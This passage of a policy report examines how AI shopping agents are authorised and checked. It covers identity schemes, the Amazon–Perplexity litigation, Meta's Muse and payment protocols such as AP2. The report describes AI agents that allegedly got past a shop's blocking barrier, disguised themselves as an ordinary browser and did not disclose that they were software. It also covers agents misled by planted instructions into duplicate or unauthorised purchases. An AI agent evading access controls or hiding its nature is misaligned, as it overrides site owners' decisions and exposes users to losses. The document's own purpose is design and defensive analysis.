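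A second project, the Estonian Information System Authority's *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, sets out how public services that receive an agent's request should verify whom the agent represents and what it may do. It treats reading information, taking an action, and giving an approval or signature as separate permissions, and having one shouldn't automatically grant another. An agent that may look up its owner's tax record would therefore need separate authority to file a return, and the owner might still have to sign it. The authority also wants people to be able to withdraw permissions and to trace every action to someone responsible.

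These are still plans. Reason Reserve has a budget of €1 million, runs from May 2026 to April 2028 and will test one selected service process. It is meant for public services, so a shop might not be able to use it to check the household assistant. But Estonia already has a system for recording who may represent whom, which Visa and GLEIF would both have to build or borrow for consumers. The authority is also motivated by a fear that public services will come to depend on foreign companies' proprietary arrangements if it doesn't make its own.

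China is developing a national identity layer for agents, alongside a national standard for connecting them. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026) examines how such a layer could keep somebody accountable for an agent without revealing their identity to any business. It contrasts this with industry practice, where "no anonymous agents" is a baseline requirement and suppliers tie each agent to a verified person or organisation. Under the anonymous design, only a lawfully authorised authority could uncover the identity, and only under due process.

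The paper calls its method split-knowledge binding. In security engineering, split knowledge means that several parties each hold part of a secret and none can reconstruct it alone. For an agent, one body might hold the record linking the agent's number to a sealed file, while another holds the record linking that file to a person. A shop could then confirm that a responsible person exists without learning their name.

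That would suit someone who buys medicine and doesn't want the pharmacy's suppliers to know. It is less convenient for a shop with a disputed $14 order. The shop could hardly ask a public authority to open a file for every small dispute, so the platform would need another way to settle them. The design also protects users much better from businesses than from the state, whose restraint depends on how well due process works.

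Estonia and China would both give public authorities a role that the card networks now want for themselves. Estonia's published plans focus on what an agent may do for its owner, while the Chinese design focuses on who may learn the owner's identity.

### Checking the shop

An agent also needs to know whom it is paying. Visa's *Getting started with Trusted Agent Protocol* describes signatures that agents send and shops check, but these signatures don't show that a shop is honest. An agent could still pay a lookalike site. The protocol only prevents that site from forwarding the agent's signed request to the real shop. This works because the signature covers the lookalike's own address.

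The household's owner named three shops, so the operator can store their web addresses and make the agent refuse all others. An ordinary encryption certificate then shows that the agent has reached the right address. An agent told to find the cheapest tablets anywhere has no such list, and the certificate is weak evidence that a shop is genuine, since a fraudster can easily get a valid one for a newly registered name.

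If an agent pays by card, someone has already done part of the work of checking the shop. Card networks have long let a shop take cards only after a bank or payment company, known as the acquirer, has signed it up, and their rules require the acquirer to vet it. Some fraudulent shops still get through, but a customer whose goods never arrive can usually dispute the charge.

Bank transfers offer less protection. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the account number before sending a euro transfer and warn the payer if they don't match (Regulation 2024/886). The check can expose an invoice on which someone has changed the account number, if the agent receives the warning and stops. It won't expose a dishonest company that uses an account in its own name.

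For larger purchases, an agent could ask the supplier for the kind of credential GLEIF wants agents to present, and trace it to a registered company. The agent would then know which legal entity it was paying, but not whether that entity had ever delivered an order. Many small shops have no LEI, so an agent that required one would mostly buy from large companies.

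## Agent makers who want customers free to choose any agent

Perplexity, an AI company whose Comet browser can shop for its user, thinks customers, not shops or card networks, should choose the agent. After an appeals court ruled in its favour in August 2026, a spokesperson said the company would keep fighting for people's right "to choose whatever AI they want", according to *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* in The Indian Express.

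These agent makers argue from what a customer is already allowed to do. The household's owner can order dishwasher tablets by hand through an account at each of the three shops. If the assistant orders the same box through the same account, the shop makes the same sale. Perplexity compared its software to Apple's Safari browser, which fills in a shopper's address and card details at checkout (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*).

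Shops can also have commercial reasons to refuse an agent. Perplexity accused Amazon of wanting to keep showing adverts to people, since agents "don't have eyeballs". Amazon also builds its own shopping agents (The Business Times, *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI agent from its retail site*, 2026). If a shop can refuse every agent but its own, its customers are left with one that has little reason to look for cheaper tablets elsewhere.

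Amazon compares shopping agents to food delivery apps, which it says need a restaurant's agreement before taking orders on its behalf. But a delivery app brings a restaurant orders from strangers, while the household assistant acts for someone who already has an account. Perplexity's comparison to autofill also has a weakness, because autofill can't pick the wrong product or follow instructions planted in a product page.

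### A right to delegate, with conditions

*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) makes the most careful case for letting customers choose their agents. It defines a delegation right as an account holder's right to let software use privileges the holder already has. The holder can withdraw that permission at any time and remains the account holder. The software may do only what the holder could do and has authorised. The right covers only how the holder operates the account, so it doesn't entitle an agent to copy a shop's catalogue or demand a special interface.

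Their economic model has a user, an agent maker and a platform such as a shop. Each invests before they bargain over the proceeds. The model divides the proceeds by the Shapley value, a standard formula that gives each party the average amount it adds across all the orders in which the three could join.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that automated shopping creates $90 of value if the user, the agent maker and the shop all cooperate. If the shop can block the agent, the other two can create nothing without it, and the formula gives each party $30. If the user has a right to delegate, the user and the agent maker could still create $60 without the shop, and the formula gives them $40 each and the shop $10.

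The veto also affects what the agent maker builds. Suppose it could spend $2.50 on an improvement that adds $6 to both totals. Its share would rise by $2 if the shop has a veto and by $3 if the shop doesn't, so it would make the improvement only if the shop has no veto. Economists use the term *hold-up* for when people invest too little because someone else can later block them and claim part of the return.

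An unconditional right to use any agent creates a different problem, because an agent maker will spend too little on preventing harm it doesn't fully pay for, such as overloading a shop's website or exposing other people's messages. Zhang and Xu therefore propose *certified delegation*, under which a platform could not refuse an agent merely for being software if the agent met a published risk standard, but could still refuse agents that did not meet it.

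Certification alone would not be enough. The user's authorisation would also have to meet these conditions:

- *Explicit.* The user knows which agent gets access, to what data, for how long, and which actions need separate confirmation.
- *Granular.* The user can authorise one task without authorising another.
- *Task-specific.* Permission to compare dishwasher tablets doesn't become permission to buy them.
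- *Revocable.* The user can end the agent's access without closing the account. Ending it cancels the agent's credentials and stops any action still in progress.

The proposal would also require extra confirmation for irreversible transfers and changes to security settings. The platform could suspend a certified agent for documented reasons, such as excessive traffic, and the agent's maker could appeal.

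Where a platform competes with agent makers, Zhang and Xu favour certification by independent auditors under public oversight, because the platform could use safety rules to keep rivals out. Amazon is an example of such a platform. Card networks have less reason to favour one shopping agent over another, but they do have a reason to favour agents that pay by card.

The case for certified delegation is persuasive if an auditor can measure the risk. The model represents risk as a single number, but a real auditor would have to judge how often an agent obeys planted instructions, and that rate could change with the agent's next update. The simulations use assumed values and don't show how much anyone would gain in practice.

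### Amazon takes Perplexity to court

After months of dispute, Amazon sued Perplexity on 4 November 2025, its first legal action against an AI company over shopping agents, according to PPC Land (2026). Amazon had put up a technical barrier on 19 August to keep Perplexity's Comet out of customers' accounts. Its complaint alleges that Perplexity released an update within 24 hours that got past the barrier (PPC Land, 2026).

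In a letter of 31 October, Amazon (2025) objected that Perplexity's terms let it collect customers' passwords and payment details while disclaiming responsibility for data security. Amazon also complained that Comet didn't offer customers the option of adding a product to an existing delivery.

Amazon's most serious complaint was that Perplexity concealed its agent. A browser identifies itself to each website with a short text called the *user-agent string*. Perplexity chose not to use a string that would reveal when its agent was active, which would have allowed Amazon to block it, according to the National Law Review. MediaPost's *Judge Bans Perplexity Shopping Agent From Amazon* reports that Amazon alleged Perplexity had designed Comet to pass as Google Chrome.

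On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco granted a preliminary injunction that would bar Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site until the court decides the case. Chesney delayed the injunction for a week, and stays during the appeal then kept it from taking effect, according to *Who's Really at the Keyboard?* (Sheridan, Brooks and colleagues, 2026).

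### Why it mattered whose computer contacted Amazon

The Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, which covers the western United States, threw out the injunction on 4 August 2026. Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. Amazon had to show that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation or beyond its authorisation, obtained information, and caused a loss of at least $5,000 within a year. The outcome of the appeal depended on the word "accessed".

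The Comet browser runs on the user's own computer. When the user asks for dishwasher tablets, the browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Comet's agent, the Assistant, takes a screenshot and sends it to Perplexity's servers, which return an instruction, such as which button to press. The Assistant presses it, and the browser contacts Amazon again. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's. The court found the clearest account of this in *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with Mozilla and others.

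Amazon argued that Perplexity's servers were not passive if they directed every step. The three judges replied that the user entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help, and that Perplexity's servers did not enter them merely by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. The judges added that the Assistant itself could not break the law because it was "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*).

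The judges also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in the defendant's favour. On Amazon's reading, customers might have faced criminal liability for helping Perplexity gain access. Amazon's claim under California's computer-access law failed too. That law may define access more broadly, but liability still depends on which person gained access or caused it, and the judges again concluded that this was the user.

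Power Ventures ran a website that gathered people's social media accounts in one place. In an earlier case, *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held the company liable because it kept accessing Facebook after Facebook told it to stop, even though its users had given it permission. The judges in the Perplexity case distinguished the two because, on the evidence before them, Perplexity had not accessed Amazon's computers at all. Technical design therefore matters, and the law firm WSGR concludes that agent companies should avoid direct connections between their own servers and the sites their tools use.

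The household assistant might not benefit from the ruling. It runs on the operator's servers, works from an instruction the user gave weeks earlier and may hold the user's login. The National Law Review lists all three as facts that could change the outcome. So two agents could buy the same box for the same customer, and only one operator would be safe from a hacking claim. A shop can learn very little from the browser's location about whether an agent is safe or whether the customer authorised the purchase.

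### What Amazon can still do

The judges wrote that they were not creating "a new legal regime governing agentic AI". They left open whether Perplexity could be liable under other laws, including tort law, which covers civil wrongs. In a footnote, they added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service. A customer who uses an agent may therefore break a contract even without facing a hacking charge. The law professor Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's article, asks where the ruling leaves Perplexity's users if Perplexity escapes liability. A shop would be reluctant to sue its own customers, but it could close their accounts.

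On 18 August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on 10 September. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) quotes the court's warning, in its August opinion, that an injunction "would impair consumer choice".

Amazon filed an amended complaint on 21 September that relied more on contract law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, Amazon also accused Perplexity of making a statement to the Ninth Circuit that data from Perplexity's own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove this, it could undermine the factual basis of the August ruling.

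At a hearing on 20 November, the judge indicated that a claim about the conduct of Perplexity's employees might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the amended suit but let Amazon's claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*). No court has yet decided whether a shop's terms can stop customers from using an agent of their choice.

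### Amazon blocks Muse

Meta launched its agent Muse on 8 September 2026, and within a week it was the top free app in Apple's US store, according to Digital Trends' *Amazon just kicked Meta’s AI shopper out of the digital mall*. Amazon asked Meta to remove Amazon's shop from Muse, and Meta declined. On the evening of 20 September, Amazon began blocking the agent and used pop-ups to tell shoppers that Muse violated its conditions of use. Bishop (2026) first reported the block that night in *Amazon blocks Meta’s Muse AI assistant in new standoff over agentic shopping*.

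Amazon said that Meta had never told it Muse would use the store, that the agent did not identify itself while browsing, and that it appeared to capture and store customers' login details. Meta had already said in its launch announcement that credentials go into secure storage, where Muse can use them without seeing them. Muse pays with a single-use card number from the payment service Link, according to Engadget's *Amazon bars Meta's Muse AI from shopping on its site*. These measures could protect a password or card number from a misled agent, but they don't show the shop that an agent is present.

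There is some independent evidence that Muse doesn't announce itself. In *Does Meta's Muse AI Agent try to pretend it's human?*, Loosemore (2026) describes a small test on a site he built to look up British bin collection days. He offered the same information through an ordinary website, an interface for programs, and a server using the Model Context Protocol, which Schwab also plans to use. When a friend in the US asked Muse for a collection date, Muse used the ordinary website as a person would and did not declare that it was an agent. This was one request to one site, so it doesn't show how Muse behaves elsewhere, but it fits Amazon's account.

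Amazon's own practice is less strict than what it asks of Meta. It wants agents to get a shop's agreement before they buy there, but its own tool for buying from other companies' sites, Buy for Me, puts the burden on brands to opt out. Amazon does say Buy for Me identifies itself.

Agent makers have a reason not to disclose that their agents are software, because a shop can easily block an agent that identifies itself. Zhang and Xu propose that an agent should have to disclose that it is software where that matters to the shop, and that in return the shop shouldn't be allowed to refuse a certified agent for being software. US law doesn't currently impose this exchange. Even so, *Delegation Rights* doesn't support agents that hide from a shop or evade its barriers, because it excludes agents that override access controls. If Amazon's allegations about Comet are true, that exclusion would apply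 to Comet, even though the paper is Comet's best academic defence.

Competition may lead some shops to admit agents even if the law doesn't require it. The Business Times expects Amazon to lose little business at first, since most people still use agents for research, but agents may send buyers to other shops if habits change. Walmart admitted Muse in November under limits that customers set.

### Poppy, a way in by agreement

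Meta and Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, announced the Personal Agent Protocol, or Poppy, on 6 October 2026. It is an open standard for how a personal agent signs in to a business and what it may do there. They published draft 0.1 three days later. *Poppy (Personal Agent Protocol)* (2026), from the independent tracker poppy.md, describes a visit in four steps.

1. *Discovery.* The agent fetches a file from a standard location on the company's website. It lists the ways to sign in and the routes the company offers.
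2. *Guest access.* The agent can check stock or ask about returns without signing in.
3. *Sign-in.* If the task needs the customer's account, the customer signs in on the company's own page, or the agent uses credentials that the customer set up earlier. Either way, the agent gets an access token through OAuth, the common standard for issuing them.
4. *Choice of access.* The customer grants either read-only access, for example to look up an order, or write access, which also lets the agent change things.

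The company decides whether the agent then uses its website, an interface for programs or the company's own agent. If the agent asks a question as a guest and then signs in to change an order, both count as one visit, so it doesn't have to start again.

The draft doesn't support payments or push notifications, and it has no permissions finer than read-only or write. The household's owner couldn't use it to set the $20 limit, or to allow orders for tablets but forbid a change of delivery address. Poppy's permission can be explicit, but it isn't granular or task-specific, as Zhang and Xu's conditions also require. Finer permissions and payments may be added later. The draft was still at version 0.1 when the tracker last checked it on 11 October.

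Poppy is also voluntary. A shop that doesn't want agents can choose not to publish the file, so the protocol helps customers only where the business has agreed. Walmart, Shopify and the payment company Stripe were among the launch partners, and OpenAI, Visa and Mastercard joined as design partners on 9 October. The announcements didn't name Amazon, Google or Anthropic. Poppy could still make the argument with shops easier to settle, because a shop that receives an agent through an agreed route no longer has to guess whether it is dealing with a person.

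### Section 1033 and the customer's representative

Congress has already given customers something close to a right to delegate access to their bank data. Section 1033 of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 financial reform law, requires banks to give consumers their own account information on request. The act defines a consumer to include "an agent, trustee, or representative acting on behalf of an individual".

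In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal regulator, issued a rule on who could act for a customer. A company such as a budgeting app would qualify if it told the customer what data it wanted and why, promised to collect only what the service reasonably needed, and obtained the customer's express consent. The customer would have to renew that consent at least once a year, and withdrawing it had to be as easy as giving it. Banks could not charge for access, but they could refuse it over a specific security risk if they applied the same standard to everyone. The rule resembles certified delegation, except that no auditor approves the company first.

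Banking groups sued at once. In 2025 the bureau, under new leadership, decided to reconsider the rule. That August it asked the public what "representative" means, including whether the word covers only someone with a fiduciary duty, a legal duty to put the customer's interests first. In October a federal court in Kentucky barred the bureau from enforcing the rule while it reconsidered.

The definition of "representative" matters to agent makers. If a representative must be a fiduciary, an operator that earns commission from shops might not qualify, and a bank could refuse it even if the customer clearly consented. A broad definition would let the customer choose almost any operator that follows the rules. The Ninth Circuit's view of an agent as the user's tool doesn't settle which definition applies, because the court was interpreting a different law, and an operator that receives and stores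 bank data does more than supply a tool.

Even the 2024 rule would have let banks keep blocking payments by outside agents. It covered balances, transactions and the account details another company needs to set up a payment, but it did not require banks to carry out an agent's payments.

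## Protocol designers who rely on signed, limited permissions

Engineers who design payment protocols for agents think that when the household assistant places an order, the shop should care more about whether the assistant can prove its user allowed the order than about who runs the assistant.

*Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, a Decentralized Identity Foundation draft by Bucci, Caballero and colleagues, compares an agent's identifier to a car's serial number. After a collision, the serial number is little help to the other driver in finding out who was at the wheel. Some agents exist for only a few seconds, and a malicious user can replace one with an identical copy under a new identifier. The report concludes that identity is most useful for finding a responsible person or company, but it doesn't show whether a particular order is allowed.

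A registered agent can still sign an order that breaks its user's limit, as with Visa's agent signatures. An unknown developer's agent might carry a permission that the user signed for exactly this box of tablets, and the shop can check it without having heard of the developer. Signed permissions therefore suit people who want customers to be free to choose any agent.

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) takes this idea furthest. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* treats every agent as a possible attacker, because AP2's designers assume nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection. They intend the limits to hold even if the agent misbehaves.

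Identity still matters because a shop with a disputed order needs somebody to complain to. AP2 also lets shops accept only agents they trust. The permission itself depends on an identity check, because somebody has to vouch that the key used to sign it belongs to the cardholder.

### Permissions that can only get narrower

Computer scientists call a permission of this kind a *capability*. Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn introduced the term in 1966 while working out how several people's programs could safely share one computer. A capability points to one object, such as a file, and lists what its holder may do with that object. A program without a capability for a file can't open it, no matter who is running the program.

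The holder of a capability can pass on all of its rights or only some. For example, someone who can read and change a file can give a colleague permission only to read it. The colleague can't restore the right to change it.

The same rule works for money. Suppose a permission covers a set of shops, with a limit per purchase, a total budget and an end date. Any permission derived from it must not add shops, raise the purchase limit or the budget, or end later. The household's owner could let the assistant spend $20 a purchase at three shops, and the assistant could let a second agent spend $15 a purchase at one of them. If the second agent presents both signed permissions, the shop can compare them line by line.

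Bucci and colleagues use the security researcher Marc Stiegler's list of seven things people can do when they share in everyday life, several of which a shared bank password does not allow. People can share without delay, share only part of what they have, let the recipient share further, combine permissions from different people, take a permission back, hold someone responsible for its use, and do all this with people in other organisations.

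### The confused deputy

Norm Hardy described in 1988 how a program with a valid identity could still do damage. A computing company let customers use its compiler, which had permission to write in one of the company's directories. The compiler recorded usage statistics there, and the company kept its billing records in the same directory. When a customer told the compiler to write its debugging output to a file and gave the name of the billing file, the compiler overwrote the billing records.

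The customer had no right to access that file, but the compiler did, and the computer checked only the compiler's rights. Security engineers call the compiler a *confused deputy* because it was acting for both the company and the customer, and used the company's power to carry out the customer's instruction.

An agent that serves many people can make the same mistake. Suppose the household assistant's operator can charge the stored cards of thousands of customers. One customer asks the assistant to pay with "card 4471", which belongs to a stranger. The shop checks the signature and finds that it comes from a registered agent whose reputable operator is allowed to charge card 4471. Every identity check passes, so the stranger pays for the tablets. If the request had to include a permission for card 4471, it would fail, because this customer never received one.

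Bucci and colleagues trace the confused deputy problem to systems that let someone name a resource separately from the permission to use it. AP2 doesn't fully remove that separation. An AP2 agent stores its mandates and picks one for each order, and the protocol lets the operator decide how the agent picks. An operator that stored all users' mandates together and made them usable with the same agent key could recreate the problem. Separate keys and storage for each user would help prevent this.

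### Authenticated delegation

South, who wrote the OpenID Foundation's white paper on agent identity, had already proposed a general design with several colleagues in January 2025. Their paper, *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, builds on the systems that websites use for logins. One token identifies the user, another describes the agent, and a *delegation token* refers to both and specifies what the agent may do and under what conditions. A shop or bank that receives the delegation token can trace the agent's authority back to a person.

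A bank's software can't enforce an instruction like "buy household supplies", so South and colleagues also proposed translating plain-language instructions into structured permissions that people can inspect and software can apply.

Much of this reappears in later payment protocols, which also link a user to an agent through a signed grant. It is hard to tell how much their designers took from the paper. AP2's reference list, for example, contains technical standards but not the paper. The payment protocols also had to link the permission to one exact order, which a general design doesn't need to do.

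### A purchase under AP2 while the user is away

Google announced AP2 on 16 September 2025. The first version focused on card payments that the user approves at the time of purchase, while version 0.2 also describes purchases that an agent makes alone. The FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry body that sets login standards, announced on 28 April that it would develop standards for agent payments from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent.

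AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* splits the user's permission into two mandates. The agent shows the shop a *checkout mandate*, which covers the goods. It shows a *payment mandate*, which covers the money, to the *credential provider*, the company (such as a digital wallet provider) that supplies the payment details. Both mandates start out *open*, meaning they contain limits but no particular order. The agent later adds a *closed* version for one final order.

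If the household's owner wanted a single box of dishwasher tablets, the purchase would go like this:

1. The assistant drafts an open checkout mandate and an open payment mandate from the owner's instruction.
2. The owner reads both on a screen that no AI model controls, for example in a wallet app, and confirms with a fingerprint. The app signs both. They include the assistant's public key, so that only the assistant can use them. The owner can now put the phone away.
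3. On the ninth, the assistant fills a basket at one of the shops. The shop signs a description of the order, with the items and the $14 total.
4. The assistant writes a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate for this order, and signs both with its own key.
5. The assistant sends the open and closed payment mandates to the wallet company, which checks the signatures and compares the payment with the owner's limits. If everything fits, the wallet company issues a token for this purchase. It may involve the card network at this point.
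6. The assistant sends the token and both checkout mandates to the shop. The shop checks that the order still matches its basket and meets the owner's limits on goods, then asks its payment processor to charge the $14.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this order. The shop and the processor each return a signed receipt.

These documents are linked by *hashes*. A hash is a short code that a program computes from data, and in practice nobody can find different data that gives the same code. Both closed mandates contain the hash of the order that the shop signed, so if the shop later swaps the box for an $18 one, the hash no longer matches. Each closed mandate also contains the hash of its open mandate, so a thief can't attach it to somebody else's looser permission. The open payment mandate contains the hash of the open checkout mandate, so the money can't be spent on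 unrelated goods.

The split also limits what each company learns. The wallet company sees the shop and the amount, but only a hash of the basket. It might try to guess the contents by hashing every likely order, so AP2 requires the shop to use a signature method that adds a random element. The shop sees only the limits that apply to its own order, and the assistant can hide the names of the other two shops.

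The owner's bank checks the mandate if it also provides the wallet or if the card network passes the mandate on. Otherwise, it receives only an ordinary payment request, perhaps with a flag that an agent was involved.

AP2 also lets the operator sign the open mandates after showing them to the user on a screen that the AI model can't control. This is easier to set up because users don't need a special credential on their phones. AP2's printed samples use an operator's key. But the shop then has to trust the operator's claim that the user agreed, much as it does with Visa's agent signatures. This approach improves on Visa's signatures because the operator writes down the limits, so the shop and the wallet company can check the order against them.

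### Writing the household's rule as a mandate

AP2's *Payment Mandate* defines the limits on money, and the checkout mandate has its own limits on shops and goods. The household's instruction would translate roughly as follows:

| The owner's rule | How AP2 can express it | Who can check it |
|---|---|---|
| At most $20 a purchase | A maximum amount of 2000 cents | Wallet company, network, payment processor |
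| Three named shops | A list of allowed payees, and a list of allowed merchants | Wallet company and shop |
| At most $200 a month | A budget, with permission to reuse the mandate | Whoever keeps the running total |
| Household supplies only | Product numbers and quantities | Shop |
| Until 31 December | A range of payment dates | Wallet company, network, payment processor |

The $20 limit and the list of shops are easy to express in a signed permission. A company that doesn't recognise a limit must treat the order as breaking it, so an outdated system can't skip the restriction. The shop can then ask the agent to bring the owner back to approve the order.

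The draft defines the maximum amount as a whole number of cents, but the example underneath uses 100.50. Programmers would need to resolve this inconsistency before relying on the draft. If one company writes the household's $20 limit as 20.00 and another reads it as cents, the assistant can spend only 20 cents. If the first company writes the limit as 2000 cents and the second reads it as dollars, the assistant can spend $2,000.

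The monthly limit is more awkward because AP2's budget is a total for the life of the mandate and doesn't reset each month. Setting the frequency to "monthly" would limit the assistant to one purchase a month, since frequency controls the gap between payments. The owner could instead sign a separate $200 mandate for each month, with matching dates, and let the assistant use it on demand.

"Household supplies" is the hardest limit to express, because AP2 identifies goods by product number. Suppose the owner asks for one box of tablets, either brand A or brand B, and two bottles of soap. The shop has to match each item in the basket to an entry on the owner's list without exceeding the quantity of any item or entry. A basket with one box of brand A and two bottles of soap passes because all three items match. A basket with one box of each brand and one bottle of soap fails because the list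 allows only one box of tablets, so only two of the three items match. AP2 suggests treating the matching as a maximum-flow problem, a standard calculation of the most that can pass through a network.

This works for a shopping list but not for an instruction to replace whatever runs out. The owner would have to list every acceptable product in advance, or not limit the goods and rely only on the $20 cap. AP2's examples are closer to the shopping list: a pair of shoes once the price falls below $100, or two concert tickets for no more than $1,000.

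### Mastercard's chain and OpenAI's token

Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), a draft specification, uses a chain of signatures much like AP2's. The chain starts with a credential, valid for about a year, that links the user's card to a key on the user's device. The user signs the agent's limits with that key, and the limits last between 24 hours and 30 days. The agent then signs the final payment details for the card network and the final order for the shop. Both of the agent's signatures expire after about five minutes, and a matching hash connects them.

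Because the chain runs through the user's own device, it is better evidence of the user's consent than a mandate that an operator signed. Its limits on goods are weaker, because software enforces the amount, the shop and the payee but treats details such as brand, colour and size as background information. If the assistant bought the wrong brand of tablets for $14 from the right shop, the enforceable limits might not catch it.

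OpenAI and Stripe's Agentic Commerce Protocol relies on a restricted payment token. Once the user has approved a purchase, OpenAI asks the shop's payment company for a token and forwards it to the shop, according to OpenAI's *Delegated Payment Spec*. The sample request in the protocol's *Delegate payment* limits the token to one use at one shop in one checkout session, and sets a maximum amount and an expiry time. Stripe's version is the Shared Payment Token, according to Eco's *ACP Agentic Commerce Protocol Explained*.

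The token is much simpler for a shop to handle, because the payment company enforces the limits and nobody has to verify a chain of mandates. But the sample request contains no statement signed by the user, so the payment company has to trust that OpenAI asked for the user's approval. That is reasonable when the user has just approved a $14 basket on screen. It is less satisfactory when the agent buys alone, because there is no approved basket to compare with the order, and the limits the user set in advance become the main evidence of what they agreed to.

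A one-time token also can't enforce the household's $200 monthly limit. Ten $20 tokens would use it up, and something outside the tokens has to stop the eleventh.

### How a $200 limit becomes $600

If three shops each counted spending separately against a $200 limit, the agent could spend $600. In general, n separate counters, each with a limit of L, allow total spending of n × L.

The payments company Dakota gives each payee on a mandate a separate budget unless the mandate has an overall ceiling. Without a ceiling, adding a fourth shop to the household's list would raise the possible total to $800, even though nobody had changed an amount. Dakota therefore lets customers add a payee only if the mandate has an overall ceiling. It also counts payments scheduled through Dakota against the budget before they go out, so an agent can't promise the same money twice.

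AP2's budget limit needs somebody to keep a similar total. A wallet company can do it if every payment goes through that wallet, and a payment processor can if all three shops use it. In June 2026, Farigate, which provides software for checking AP2 mandates, recorded budget limits but didn't yet enforce them.

Even one shared total can fail if two orders arrive together. Suppose the assistant has spent $180 of its $200 monthly limit, and sends a $14 order to one shop and a $12 order to another at the same moment. The system checks both orders before it records either. It approves both because each is under the remaining $20, and the month's spending reaches $206.

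Blackburn, Hines and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Authority*, propose to reserve the money before paying. They work for ChainIT, a company that designed the system for organisations, but the same steps would work for the household:

1. The assistant proposes the $14 payment. The system computes a hash of the exact instruction, including the payer, the payee, the receiving account and the amount.
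2. The system checks that the owner's permission is still valid and covers this payment.
3. A shared record reserves $14. It handles competing requests one at a time, and accepts a request only if money spent, money reserved and the new amount together come to no more than $200. Here the total is $180 + $0 + $14 = $194, so the record accepts it.
4. When the $12 request reaches the record, the total would be $180 + $14 + $12 = $206. The record refuses it.
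5. The system issues a credential that can authorise only the $14 payment, works once and expires within seconds or minutes.
6. A payment gateway recomputes the hash from the instruction it is about to send. If somebody has changed the receiving account, the hash differs and the gateway stops. Otherwise it uses up the credential and sends the payment.

In Blackburn and colleagues' example, two $4,000 requests compete for the last $5,000 of a company's monthly limit, and only one succeeds.

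The gateway may send a payment and get no response. It must then check whether the payment went through before trying again, because a second attempt could pay the shop twice. The $14 would have to stay reserved in the meantime, so one slow payment could block another that the owner would have approved.

Reservation prevents the $600 problem only if the assistant has no other way to pay. If one of the shops had the owner's card on file, the assistant could order there without using the shared record. Blackburn and colleagues therefore let the AI model propose payments but keep account credentials and final control away from it. Existing card and bank systems also don't generally accept ChainIT's credential, so each needs a gateway. The paper describes the company's own design and gives no trial results, but banks already do much the same when they hold part of a customer's credit for a hotel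 deposit.

For the household, a separate card number with a $200 monthly limit would solve most of this. A shared record is more useful to a company whose agents pay by card, wire and bank transfer from several accounts, because no single bank has a record of all the spending.

### Stopping a second use

A mandate is data, so anyone who obtains it can copy it. AP2 makes most copies useless. An open mandate works only with the agent's private key, so a thief would need that key too. A stolen closed payment mandate can't be used for a different order, because it contains the hash of the original one. AP2's samples also name the intended recipient and, like Visa's signatures, include a nonce.

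The agent itself is harder to stop, because it has the key. Suppose the owner signs a mandate for one $14 box, but the agent malfunctions or is tricked, and sends an order to three shops at once. Each shop sees a genuine mandate and an order within its limits, so the owner receives three boxes and pays $42.

AP2 instructs the operator to put ordinary, predictable code between the AI model and the signing key. That code must not sign a second order under the same mandate unless it has a receipt showing that the first one failed, and the AI model must not be able to alter the receipts. Wallet companies, networks and payment processors may also reject overlapping orders, but under AP2 they don't have to. The main defence therefore runs on the operator's computers, where an intruder might switch it off. Requiring wallet companies to check for overlapping orders would be safer, because they see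 all the payments made through them and don't depend on the operator's code.

Blackburn and colleagues cite work by Lan and others that adds this kind of single-use enforcement to AP2 for cases where many requests arrive at once. Tokens in the Agentic Commerce Protocol avoid much of this problem because each is limited from the start to one checkout at one shop.

AP2's rules on preventing reuse and allowing repeat purchases are also not fully consistent. Its general rule allows an agent to present an open mandate again only after a rejection, but its recurrence limit depends on the agent presenting the same mandate many times. The household assistant needs to make repeat purchases, so its operator would have to decide how to combine the two rules.

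### When one agent hires another

The household assistant might pass part of its job to a second agent, such as one that specialises in finding cheap detergent. AP2's designers think their mandates could support this, but they left it out of the current version. Madhira describes a longer chain at an insurance company, where a coordinating agent passes work to specialists that assess damage or negotiate a settlement. At each step, the new agent's authority must stay the same or get narrower.

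Checking each step separately isn't enough to protect a shared budget. If the assistant has $200 and gives two helpers permission to spend $150 each, each helper's permission is narrower than the assistant's, but together they can spend $300. The assistant could divide the money so that the helpers' budgets never add up to more than $200. This needs no central record, but one helper may run out while the other has money it doesn't need. Or both helpers could draw on one shared record, using the reservations that Blackburn and colleagues propose.

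A cautious user may want to forbid the assistant from passing on its authority, as the company in Blackburn and colleagues' example does with its purchasing agent. Bucci and colleagues think such bans backfire, because the assistant can get around them by sharing its secret key with another agent or by relaying that agent's requests as its own. The records would then show only the assistant, so nobody could tell which agent had chosen the detergent.

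Keeping the key in hardware the agent can't copy it from would prevent sharing but not relaying. A ban may still be useful in a contract, because it gives the user grounds to complain if the operator breaks it. As a technical control, a ban is probably weaker than letting the assistant issue a second permission for $15 at one shop, which leaves a record of who received it.

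## Open-ledger developers who let any agent register

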